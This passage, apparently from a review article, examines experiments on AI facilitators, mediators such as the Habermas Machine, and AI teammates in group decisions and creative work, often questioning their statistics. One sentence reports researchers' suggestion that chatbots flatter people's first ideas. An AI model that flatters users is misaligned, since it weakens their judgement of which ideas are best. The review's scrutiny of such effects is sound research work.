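Facilitation made 11 more groups unanimously right, but it also made three or four more unanimously wrong. Unanimous groups were therefore only slightly more likely to be right with facilitation than without it.

Whether this amounts to better judgement depends on how members would have voted in the groups that would otherwise have stayed divided. If most of these groups would have had two correct votes, a majority vote would have found the best candidate without the AI, but if most would have had one or none, the facilitator helped them reach an answer they would have missed. Córdova and colleagues do not report how many individual members voted correctly, which would help distinguish these possibilities. For groups that must agree before they can act, such as many juries, the facilitator would be useful in both cases.

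One clue is in the paper's supplement, which reports how many members of each group had seen enough facts by the end to identify the best candidate. Among groups with at least two such members, successes rose from 9 without facilitation to 16 with shared facilitation, but only to 11 with private facilitation. Among groups with one such member or none, successes rose from 6 without facilitation to 10 with shared facilitation and 15 with private facilitation.

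So shared facilitation may have worked largely by bringing out facts. With private facilitation, many groups agreed on the best candidate even though most members had not seen enough information to know why that candidate was best. Those members may have trusted the one colleague who had, or their private facilitator may have persuaded them to reconsider. The numbers are small, and the researchers treat this evidence as exploratory.

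Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 of their 186 groups, 42 of them because somebody never cast a final vote. They had set the exclusion rules in advance, but excluding groups after the discussion has started can still bias a comparison if facilitation affects who drops out.

Their tests of whether facilitation brought out more private facts were one-tailed, so they could detect only an increase. For shared facilitation, the probability that chance alone would produce an increase at least that large was 0.014. A two-tailed test, which checks for a change in either direction, would give 0.028, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The main test of correct decisions was two-tailed.

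### Objections from a machine

The devil's advocate alone could have helped, because an objection can stop a group from settling too soon. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Participants first predicted on their own whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw a statistical program's prediction and discussed the case.

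GPT-3.5 argued against either the majority's initial view or the program, and it either posted three challenges at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the program made groups significantly more accurate, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Even if no version had any effect, four independent tests would have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Arguing against the majority, which is closer to what GPT-5 did in the hiring task, had no clear effect on accuracy.

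The groups that did best rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a group's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an objection has helped. Two of the researchers, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, later worked on the hiring experiment.

Groups might also use an AI to raise objections that members are afraid to raise themselves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, set up 24 groups in which three participants played senior colleagues and one played a junior. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The assigned roles also had the seniors favour a safe option and the junior a more ambitious one.

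Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also reworded any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own, so the seniors could not tell which objections came from a person.

When the AI only made its own arguments, juniors were more satisfied with the decision than without it. When it also relayed the juniors' objections, they felt less safe speaking up, and their average rating for this fell from 4.25 out of 7 without AI to 3.17. Some had expected their ideas to be taken more seriously coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

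About 80% of the groups' decisions still matched what the seniors wanted. The groups did not necessarily choose badly, since the junior may have been wrong, but the result shows that making dissent more comfortable does not necessarily give it influence. A participant in an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), argued that if the outcome would be the same, deciding without AI would take less energy.

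People may find AI arguments weak even when they don't know an AI made them. In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025), students debated diets with other students and with AI agents, and learned only afterwards that some players were AI. The odds of a person changing their mind were about six times as high after talking to another person as after talking to an agent. The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 2, so newer models might be more persuasive.

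### The Habermas Machine

Lee and colleagues' AI hid a junior member's view among its own objections, whereas an AI mediator looks for common ground. The best-known experiment on AI mediation is Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which involved 5,734 people in the UK. Its system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but the design still influences research.

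The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another. Each person wrote a short opinion privately, and one model drafted several possible group statements from these opinions. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes.

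Members then read and ranked the leading drafts themselves. They wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these to produce revised drafts for another vote. A full discussion of one question took about 15 minutes.

The rule for choosing a draft involves a judgement about fairness. Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Iman would score one draft 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would each give another draft a 6. The first draft has the higher average and would win a vote by 2 to 1. The second would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that they explored both ways of using scores in an earlier version of the system. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people could sway a choice based on scores by exaggerating how much they liked or disliked a draft.

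To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. This comparison also left out the round of criticism. The machine's statements averaged 126 words against the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

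Mediation also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side, and it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60, so the increase equals one person switching to the larger side in about every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

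In 75 further groups, participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. But opinions also converged in discussions where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The procedure of writing privately and then responding to a joint statement may therefore matter more than having an AI write the statement.

The system's statements included minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

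The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement rose again. On some questions, many groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. The repeat experiment supports their earlier findings, but it isn't an independent replication because the same team tested the same system.

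### Agreement and good judgement

Tessler and colleagues could not test whether the groups' judgements became more accurate, because there is no agreed right answer to whether 16-year-olds should vote. More agreement could mean that people had understood each other's reasons, or that a well-written compromise had made them stop thinking about their objections. In the hiring experiment, which had a right answer, groups with a facilitator agreed much more often, but the answers they agreed on were only slightly more likely to be correct.

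Agreement among people and AI agents can also depend on who is in the group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) relates the proportion of agents in a group to consensus, which it measures by how similar members' wording becomes. This measure does not show whether the group has chosen well.

Some critics argue that agreement is the wrong aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe wrote in 2025 that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Volpe argues that even Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A blog post for Communications of the ACM, *Computation and Deliberation*, accepts the statistics in the 2024 experiment but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The participants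 in that experiment did not talk directly with one another, so it was unlikely to build such relationships.

This criticism is strongest when a discussion is meant to help people learn, or to expose a disagreement that someone would prefer to hide, and weaker when people need a joint position in order to act. In one such case, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used an online system between April and July 2024 to look for demands they could make together.

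Participants wrote answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. The researchers then looked for answers with support on every side. One of their methods scored each answer by its support in the least enthusiastic group:

score of an answer = lowest percentage agreeing in any group

An answer with 95% support on one side and 40% on the other scores 40, while one with 70% and 65% scores 65. A large group therefore cannot outvote a small one. Models from the GPT-4 series combined the leading answers into clearer statements, keeping participants' own words where possible. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted again.

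The process produced ten joint statements, each with at least 84% agreement on every side. Konya and colleagues present their work as a case study, not as research. It had no comparison group, so the peacebuilders might have agreed on similar statements without AI. They had also chosen to work for peace beforehand, and people who had not might have agreed on far less. Still, the joint statements were valuable to participants who wanted to address world leaders together.

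*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews research on how information about AI's involvement affects people's willingness to take part. It concludes that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those people stay away, the remaining participants may agree more easily but represent the public less well.

Mediation also takes up participants' time. An AI can combine hundreds of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes leaving this work to AI proxies. But in the 2024 experiment, people changed their minds after reading and criticising a joint statement. If proxies do the reading and criticising, a group could end up with a statement of agreement while its members disagree as much as before.

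## Experiments on teams that produce work with AI

Teams also produce work that has no single correct answer, such as product proposals, advertisements and plans, so researchers usually ask people to rate it. The researchers can then check whether individuals' results would have predicted the team's score.

### A colleague, a chatbot or both

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In 2024, each spent a day online working on a real problem from their part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as is usual when the company starts such projects. Experts scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing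 who had used AI.

The table shows average quality, in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI:

| | One person | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 (154 solutions) | 0.245 (115 solutions) |
| With AI | 0.373 (155 solutions) | 0.392 (126 solutions) |

People working alone with AI did slightly better than pairs without it, though chance could explain the difference. On this task, a chatbot seems to have made up for the lack of a colleague.

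It is less clear how much AI helped teams. If the benefits of a colleague and of AI added up, teams with AI would have scored 0.618. They scored 0.392, hardly more than one person with AI. AI raised the scores of individuals by 0.373 but those of teams by only 0.147, and the gain for teams is not statistically significant (p = 0.242). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.10 in team scores to a rise of 0.40.

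Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 40% of the individual gain came from help with work that teams also have to do, and 60% from AI standing in for a colleague. They call this split indicative, but even that may be too strong, because their published standard errors are compatible with anything from 0.55 below the predicted 0.618 to 0.10 above it. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, cite an earlier version of the study for the opposite idea, that the benefits of AI and of human collaboration can add up. Their reason is that teams with AI scored highest, but the margin was only 0.019.

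Companies often care more about their few best ideas than about the average. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 126 teams with AI (15.0%) produced a solution in the top tenth, as did 11 of the 115 teams without AI, 12 of the 155 individuals with AI, and 9 of the 154 individuals without it. Dell’Acqua and colleagues emphasise that teams with AI were almost three times as likely to reach the top tenth as individuals without AI, but those groups differ in both teamwork and access to AI. The difference between teams with and without AI could easily be chance (p = 0.190), while the difference between teams and individuals who all had AI is more suggestive (p = 0.061).

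A team also takes up two people's time. If two people each worked alone with AI, and their chances of success were independent, at least one of them would produce a top solution about 15% of the time, the same rate as teams with AI. The real figure might be lower, because people who use the same chatbot may succeed or fail on the same problems. Somebody would also have to recognise the better solution.

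Recognising the best idea was harder with AI. Everyone produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. Teams without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and teams with AI. A random choice would pick it 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots flatter people's first ideas, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not think of themselves. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved all five.

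AI also changed the kind of solutions people proposed. Among people working alone without AI, researchers favoured technical solutions and commercial staff favoured market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Teams without AI tended to propose solutions that were either technical or commercial, while solutions from teams with AI were more often in between. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the split among teams without AI to one member dominating the team, although they did not measure who had more influence. Solutions made with AI also resembled one another more closely.

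It is hard to say how much people contributed when they had AI. In many solutions, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the chatbot. The experiment did not test the chatbot alone, so it cannot show whether people improved on its answers. Solutions written with AI were also more than twice as long, at about 900 words. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and quality in solutions written without AI, but those averaged only about 400 words.

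### An AI partner instead of a human one

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested what happens when AI replaces a colleague. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. In a shared online workspace, 976 of them worked with another person and 1,258 with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, rewrite the text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only people could submit an advertisement. Nobody knew beforehand which kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an agent realised it was an AI.

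In 40 minutes, a person with an agent submitted 5.8 advertisements on average, while two people working together submitted 7.6. Output per person was therefore 50% higher with an agent, but output per team was 24% lower. At that rate, two people each working with their own agent would have submitted 11.6 advertisements.

Some of this gain may have come from not having to consult a colleague. In human pairs, both people had to confirm each advertisement before it counted. Nobody in the experiment worked alone without AI, so it does not show how many advertisements one unaided person would have made.

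People sent 56% more messages to an agent than to a human partner, and a larger share of these messages were about the task. They edited the text much less when working with an agent, which wrote 58% of it. Human pairs made more advertisements when more of their conversation was friendly, while people with agents got better ratings when they kept to the task. These last two findings are correlations, and human pairs may have been friendlier because they were already working well together.

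In their abstract, Ju and Aral also credit task-focused communication with higher productivity among people with agents. Their estimates barely support this. They imply that someone who wrote only about the task would produce about half an advertisement more than someone who never mentioned it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements. On a seven-point scale, those made with agents scored 0.32 higher for text and 0.14 lower for images, and raters were no more or less likely to say they would click on them. Their texts were also more alike, especially when the agent wrote more of the text. Testing one person with an agent could have shown the better text and weaker images, but not the loss of variety.

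Ju and Aral then ran almost 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements by human pairs and by people with agents did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and how long people read the report afterwards. Advertisements with better-rated text got slightly more clicks, so Ju and Aral infer that the agents' better writing raised the click rate by about 1%. Since only 0.14% of appearances led to a click, this would mean about 15 extra clicks per million appearances. The direct comparison is compatible with anything from 6% fewer clicks to 4% more, so it can't confirm such a small gain.

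### Before or after the team chooses

At Procter & Gamble, people who used AI had better ideas but were worse at picking the best one. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's benefit depends on whether a team gets the AI's ideas before or after it chooses which ideas to develop.

Their model starts with a team that thinks of *n* ideas, keeps the best *k* and develops them. If the team has AI while it is still searching, it gets *a* more ideas and chooses the best *k* from the larger pool. If it only gets AI after it has chosen, it adds *r* new ideas without comparing them with the ones it has kept. Let M(*N*) be the expected average quality of the best *k* out of *N* ideas, and μ the average quality of all ideas. Then:

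advantage of early access = [M(*n* + *a*) − M(*n*)] + [*r* ÷ (*k* + *r*)] × [M(*n*) − μ] + D

The first term is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. The second is the harm from adding ideas that nobody has compared with the others. D is the difference in how fully the team can develop each proposal. It is usually positive because late ideas share the remaining time, but it can be negative if AI helps enough with development.

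Suppose each idea is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and a team keeps two. The best two of four ideas score 70 on average, and the best two of 20 score about 93. A team that keeps the best two of its own four ideas and then adds two unexamined ones averages 60. Early access is better by about 33 points, of which about 23 come from the larger pool and 10 from not adding unexamined ideas. These figures do not include D.

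A team may have good reason to add an idea without examining it. Comparing ideas takes time, and near the deadline that time may be better spent developing what the team already has. In the experiment, teams also knew that the number of proposals would count a little towards their score.

Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 with 444 students at a Chinese university, in 148 teams of three. Each team had to design products that combined two everyday things, such as shoes and a map. They spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best, and 10 minutes on a final review. Each member used the model as a private assistant but could post its answers in the team chat. The researchers randomly assigned teams to five schedules for access to the model. One schedule gave access during the search but added a warning to every answer not to rely on AI too much. Four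 experts rated the proposals without knowing which schedule a team had followed.

| Access to AI | Average creativity (out of about 7) | Written ideas when selection began | Proposals submitted | Submitted text traceable to the search stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| During search, with warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
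| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |

Teams with access during the search scored 0.36 points higher than teams with access during selection, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Both groups asked the model a similar number of questions, 14.9 per team with access during the search and 13.8 per team with access during selection. The difference in scores remains statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers chose in advance (p = 0.048), but not after two stricter ones. The experts agreed only modestly, though the difference appears when any one expert's ratings are left out.

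Teams that got access to the model late did no worse than teams without AI. They scored 0.13 points higher, which could be chance, but they missed the benefit of using it earlier.

The larger pool of ideas is the best-supported part of the explanation. Teams with early access had five times as many written ideas to choose from, although they wrote down fewer of their own (1.3 instead of 3.9). Huang and colleagues calculate that choosing the best two ideas from 20 instead of four should raise the score by 0.46 points. Teams with early access scored 0.49 points higher than teams without AI. The calculation assumes that teams always recognise the best ideas and that AI's ideas are as good as people's, so the close match may be partly luck.

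The idea that unexamined additions lowered quality has less support. Teams with late access mostly replaced their earlier ideas instead of adding to them, reusing only 11% of the ideas they had written down, compared with 32% for teams without AI. Yet proposals from the search stage were rated no higher than later ones. Either teams weren't good at choosing from their small pools of ideas, or the AI's help with development made up for the ideas they abandoned.

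Earlier AI use also changed what teams asked it to do. During selection, teams with late access devoted 29% of their questions to finding new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had AI from the start. Both groups used the same model, with the same instructions to help refine ideas. Some of the difference came from teams getting used to the tool, but most of it remained after the researchers excluded each team's first three questions.

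Under late access, 9.6% of the AI's suggestions reached the final submission without the whole team ever discussing them, compared with 3.9% under early access. This resembles Ruth keeping her phone call to herself, except that here the unshared information ended up in the team's work. But the rate was 11.3% in the selection stage among teams with AI throughout, and their proposals were as good as those of teams with early access. Undiscussed suggestions therefore can't by themselves explain the lower ratings.

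How much timing matters also depends on what the team needs. Teams with late access submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, and their best proposals scored 0.43 points higher. Early access improved the best proposal by a further 0.22 points, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. A company that wants one good product might still benefit from late access, although a team that submits more proposals has more chances of getting a high rating by luck.

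Ten language models scored the same proposals. They gave higher scores to every group of teams with AI than to teams without it, but rated early and late access about equally. The human experts scored early access 0.59 standard deviations above late access, while the models scored it 0.08 below. A small part of this gap arises because the experts marked teams down more than the models did for each additional proposal. If the experts are right, a company that uses AI to judge its teams' work could conclude that AI helps without noticing that the company is giving teams access too late.

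The experiment has two main limitations. The assistant's instructions changed with each stage, so teams with early access used a model instructed to generate ideas, while teams with late access used one instructed to refine them. Selection always began after 15 minutes, so the results can't fully separate the effect of getting AI before the choice from the effect of getting it early in the session.

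The experiment also does not show that the effect of timing is specific to groups, because it included no designers working alone. Huang and colleagues' model treats a team as a single decision-maker, so it predicts the same effect for a lone designer. If lone designers had shown the same difference, researchers could have predicted the main result from a study of individuals, but not that some of the AI's suggestions would reach the submission without the other team members seeing them.

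### A script for using AI together

If private use lets ideas bypass the team, one solution might be to make people use AI together. Farach and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried this with 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All the employees had Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company.

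Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk through the plan, and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow these steps wrote plans that scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who worked freely. 26.8% of the pairs who had to follow the steps produced no plan, compared with 4.1% of the pairs who worked freely.

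The size of the effect is uncertain. Pairs without a script worked in the morning and pairs with one worked in the afternoon, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the results. Farach and colleagues argue that tiredness alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but people may also have left the event or had more technical trouble in the afternoon. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the pairs with a script wrote shorter plans. Adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 to 3.3 points.

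Many pairs couldn't follow the script. Among the 62 scripted pairs that produced a plan and described how they had worked, 23 never met. Their plans averaged 12.3 points, almost the same as the 12.5 for the 22 pairs who met and used Copilot together. Following the script therefore doesn't seem to have improved the plans, although the pairs who followed it may have differed in other ways.

Later, each employee wrote a document alone. Those who had followed the script received training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned about Copilot's features. The first group scored slightly higher, 18.1 out of 20 compared with 17.3, though the difference could be due to chance and fewer of them handed in a document. The training and the task differed from those in the pair exercise, so this doesn't directly test whether individual scores predict pair scores.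 Still, the individual scores gave no indication that the same people had done much worse in pairs.

The experiment shows that a script can hinder a team more than it helps, but it doesn't establish that shared use of AI is generally harmful. The employees had to meet, hold a discussion and work from a transcript in half an hour. A team that already meets every week might find the same procedure easy.

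### Creative teams made only of AI

Testing for synergy requires a score for AI working alone. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides one by comparing 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents. The teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover and some deliberately absurd scenarios.

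Five people rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. The researchers multiplied the ratings for novelty and usefulness to get a creativity score between 0 and 1. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. Almost all of the gap came from novelty, since the two kinds of team scored about the same for usefulness.

AI agents working alone scored far above the human teams, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. When agents worked in teams, the best arrangement for each model scored between 0.298 and 0.345. Hu and colleagues picked these arrangements because they had scored best, so the comparison probably overstates how much teamwork adds.

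The benefit of discussion depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, agents that produced and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, while agents that repeatedly proposed and compared ideas scored 0.308. With OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, the most capable setup, scores ranged only from 0.322 to 0.345 across all arrangements. Teams of six did no better than teams of three, whether their members were people or AI agents.

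These results set a demanding standard for hybrid groups. On tasks like these, people with AI could show augmentation without synergy, easily beating people without AI but producing less creative ideas than one agent working alone. However, the tasks only involved producing ideas. A company also needs to know whether an idea suits its factories and customers, and its employees may know relevant things that no model has learned.

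### Missing comparisons

None of these experiments includes every comparison needed to find out what people and AI contribute to a team:

| Experiment | One person | One person with AI | Human team | Human team with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertisements | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Timing of access | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
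| Gap Inc., joint plan | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI creative teams | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Results from different rows can't fill the gaps, because the tasks, models and raters differ. The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closest to having every comparison group. It lacks a group in which the chatbot worked alone, and one in which two people worked separately with AI and somebody else chose the better solution. The second would be the nominal group for a team of two with AI.

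The tasks were also short, from half an hour to a single day, and the researchers formed the teams for the experiments. New teams have had little time to learn who knows what, so AI has little shared memory to disrupt. AI might do more harm in a team that already has its own way of working, as assigning subjects to each partner did with the couples Wegner and colleagues studied. It might also do more good, because colleagues who work together for months can learn which jobs to give it and which of its suggestions to check.

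## Effects on how people talk to one another

Colleagues who have worked together for months have habits of conversation, such as what they call things, who raises objections and who usually gives way. AI could change these habits without visibly affecting the quality of the team's work. Spillover is an effect of AI use on people other than the user, or on later interaction without AI. A study of one person and one chatbot might show that Iman picks up a phrase from her assistant, but it would not show whether her colleagues Ruth and Tomas then start using it, or whether the three of them talk less.

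### Clues that steer a conversation

In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people, 69 in all, 40 minutes to solve a puzzle over video. The teams had to work out which pattern of gems went with each of several curses on treasure chests. The "octopus curse", for example, applied when none of the gems touched. Each curse had an unfamiliar symbol with no agreed name, so the teams had to find their own words for it.

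An assistant called the AI Puzzle Master joined each call as a black screen with a name. It played prerecorded clues at fixed times. It was not an LLM and could not respond to anyone. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four versions, with helpful or misleading clues in a human or a robotic voice. The helpful clue about the octopus curse pointed to the separation between the gems, and the misleading one pointed to their sizes.

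Because the timing was fixed, nothing a team said could have prompted a clue. The researchers could therefore treat each of the six interjections as a small experiment within the conversation. They compared the periods before and after a clue, both for the object it mentioned and for objects it left out. In simplified form:

effect of a clue = change for the object it mentions − average change for the other objects

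Suppose a team refers to the octopus curse four times in the few minutes before the octopus clue and ten times in the few minutes after it, an increase of six. References to each of the other curses rise by two over the same period, perhaps because the team has settled into the task. The estimated effect is the difference, four extra references. Twenty teams and six clues give 120 such comparisons. The researchers adjusted for the fact that comparisons from the same team are not independent.

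Teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object just after the assistant mentioned it as at other times. The increase did not differ significantly between helpful and misleading clues or between the two voices, but with only five teams per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

People will naturally talk about the octopus after hearing a clue about it. No team worked without an assistant, and none received the same clues from a person or on a card, so the experiment cannot show that AI directs attention better than other sources of clues. Every team also heard the clues in the same order. If teams tend to tackle the curses in roughly that order, some of the increase would have happened anyway. Still, teams with misleading clues seem to have spent some of their 40 minutes on false leads.

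### Borrowed words

The assistant also affected the words people used. One team of three mentioned the gems seven times in the first fifteen minutes and called them "diamonds" every time. Then a misleading clue in a human voice included the word "gems", and the team used that word the next eight times they mentioned them. After the second clue, one member suspected a trick, but another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master".

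For the names of the curses, the published estimates imply the following changes in the share of references that used the assistant's word, in percentage points:

| | Helpful clues | Misleading clues |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | +15 | +11 |
| Robotic voice | +6 | −1 |

Teams seem to have adopted a human-sounding assistant's names for things even when its clues were misleading, but not a misleading robotic assistant's names. The researchers' broader claim that every team adopted some of the assistant's language therefore depends on words that mattered less to the puzzle. Teams moved 11 points towards a misleading assistant's choice of these words and 16 points away from a helpful one's. The researchers suggest that people who are busy checking a dubious clue do not notice its incidental words. But this result covers only the words for gems and symbols, and the assistant never mentioned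 symbols, so it may only reflect whether people said "gem" or "diamond".

Participants rated the misleading assistant as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one, and 77% of all participants disagreed that the assistant was part of their team. People can evidently borrow words from a source they doubt. The earlier research that Zvelebilova and colleagues review is divided on whether people borrow words more from computers or from other people.

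### Carry-over into a conversation without AI

The same three researchers later added an experiment with a real LLM and published both together as *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026). In the added experiment, 97 people used GPT-4o to draft replies to customer complaints. Some used a formal bot, instructed to avoid emotion and follow company policy, and others used a friendly one, instructed to offer reassurance. The formal bot more often used words such as "regarding" and "investigation", and the friendly one words such as "sorry" and "truly".

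Each person then gave an interview without AI. On average, each of their remarks contained 3.00 words that their own bot had introduced. The researchers also counted matches with a counterfactual set of words, which stood for an AI conversation the person had not had, and found 2.79 per remark. The difference is about one extra word in every five remarks. Most of the overlap would have occurred anyway, because anyone discussing complaints is likely to use words such as "issue" and "response", which both bots used often.

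This result is better evidence about LLMs than the puzzle experiment. It shows that people who have used a chatbot can repeat some of its vocabulary to someone who hasn't, in this case the interviewer. But the researchers counted only the words of people who had used a bot, so the result does not show whether listeners adopt those words or pass them on. It also does not show how long the effect lasts.

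In their abstract, the researchers go further and call AI a "social forcefield" that influences how people think and relate to one another as well as how they speak. Their test supports the claim about thinking only weakly. Participants wrote down which strategies a customer service team should adopt, both before and after using the bot. Afterwards, the answers of people who had used the same bot were no more alike than chance would predict (p = 0.442).

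The researchers point out that such short answers make an effect hard to detect, so they also tested how each person's answer had shifted. They ran this test in 40 versions, and the lowest p-value was 0.043. One way of combining the 40 results gave a p-value of 0.142. Another gave a tiny p-value, but that method requires the tests to be independent, and all 40 used the same answers.

### Shared words and shared thought

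Even a large increase in shared words would be only indirect evidence of shared ideas. Suppose a chatbot describes Olga as "a safe pair of hands", and Ruth and Iman both start repeating the phrase. If Ruth means that Olga meets deadlines and Iman means that Olga will stay for years, a count of shared words would miss the difference.

The opposite happened in one of the puzzle teams. Its helpful assistant called one of the curses "quadruple bypass", and a member explained that this was the one they had been calling "heartbreak". The team understood which curse the clue was about but kept using its own name for it.

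Zvelebilova and colleagues also gave the puzzle teams a questionnaire, with statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and measured how similar the answers were within each team. Answers were most alike in teams with the misleading robotic assistant and least alike in teams with the misleading human-sounding one. The researchers suggest that people more easily treated the robotic voice as an outsider, which brought team members closer together.

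That explanation is speculative. It rests on five teams per version, and the p-value reported for the difference (0.041) does not match the accompanying test statistic. Similar answers could also mean that everyone agreed the team had no strategy.

Talking alike may help or hurt a team. Agreed names save time and prevent confusion, which matters when people have to tell unfamiliar symbols apart. But a word can also carry a mistaken assumption, and people who consult the same model may all adopt it. The puzzle experiment analysed attention and language, but not whether teams that borrowed more words solved more of the puzzle.

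### Teammates nobody recognised as AI

Participants in the puzzle experiment knew that the assistant was supposed to be an AI, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, did not tell participants that a teammate might be artificial. Their 905 participants joined 572 three-member text chats, some of which included one or two AI agents. Each group had ten minutes to rank equipment for surviving in the cold, discuss a dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot.

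The agents had either a supportive persona, which offered encouragement and built consensus, or a contrarian one, which questioned assumptions and disagreed. Each agent scanned the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, which works out to about 12 messages in ten minutes.

Afterwards, participants labelled 30.8% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

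Only the groups with two people and one agent can show how an agent affects talk between people. Members of groups with a contrarian agent reported feeling less able to take risks or raise problems, with psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups. A supportive agent had no clear effect on psychological safety. Raters who did not know which groups included AI scored discussions with a contrarian agent 0.86 standard deviations lower than all-human discussions, and those with a supportive agent 0.59 higher.

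These figures seem to describe only one of the three tasks, although Yan and colleagues present the effects as holding across tasks. Their statistical model allows the effects to differ between tasks.

The measures also do not isolate what happened between the two people. The raters judged the whole chat, so a warm and engaged agent could raise the score with its own messages. Someone who felt less safe may have been reacting to the agent's objections, even if the other person treated them no differently. The analysis of wording compared agents with people and with other agents. It did not compare people who had an agent in their group with people who did not.

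The experiment also did not include a person instructed to be contrarian. Since most participants did not recognise the agent as AI, they may have reacted as they would to any colleague who kept disagreeing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about disagreeable teammates than about AI, although software makes it easy to put the same disagreeable teammate in thousands of groups.

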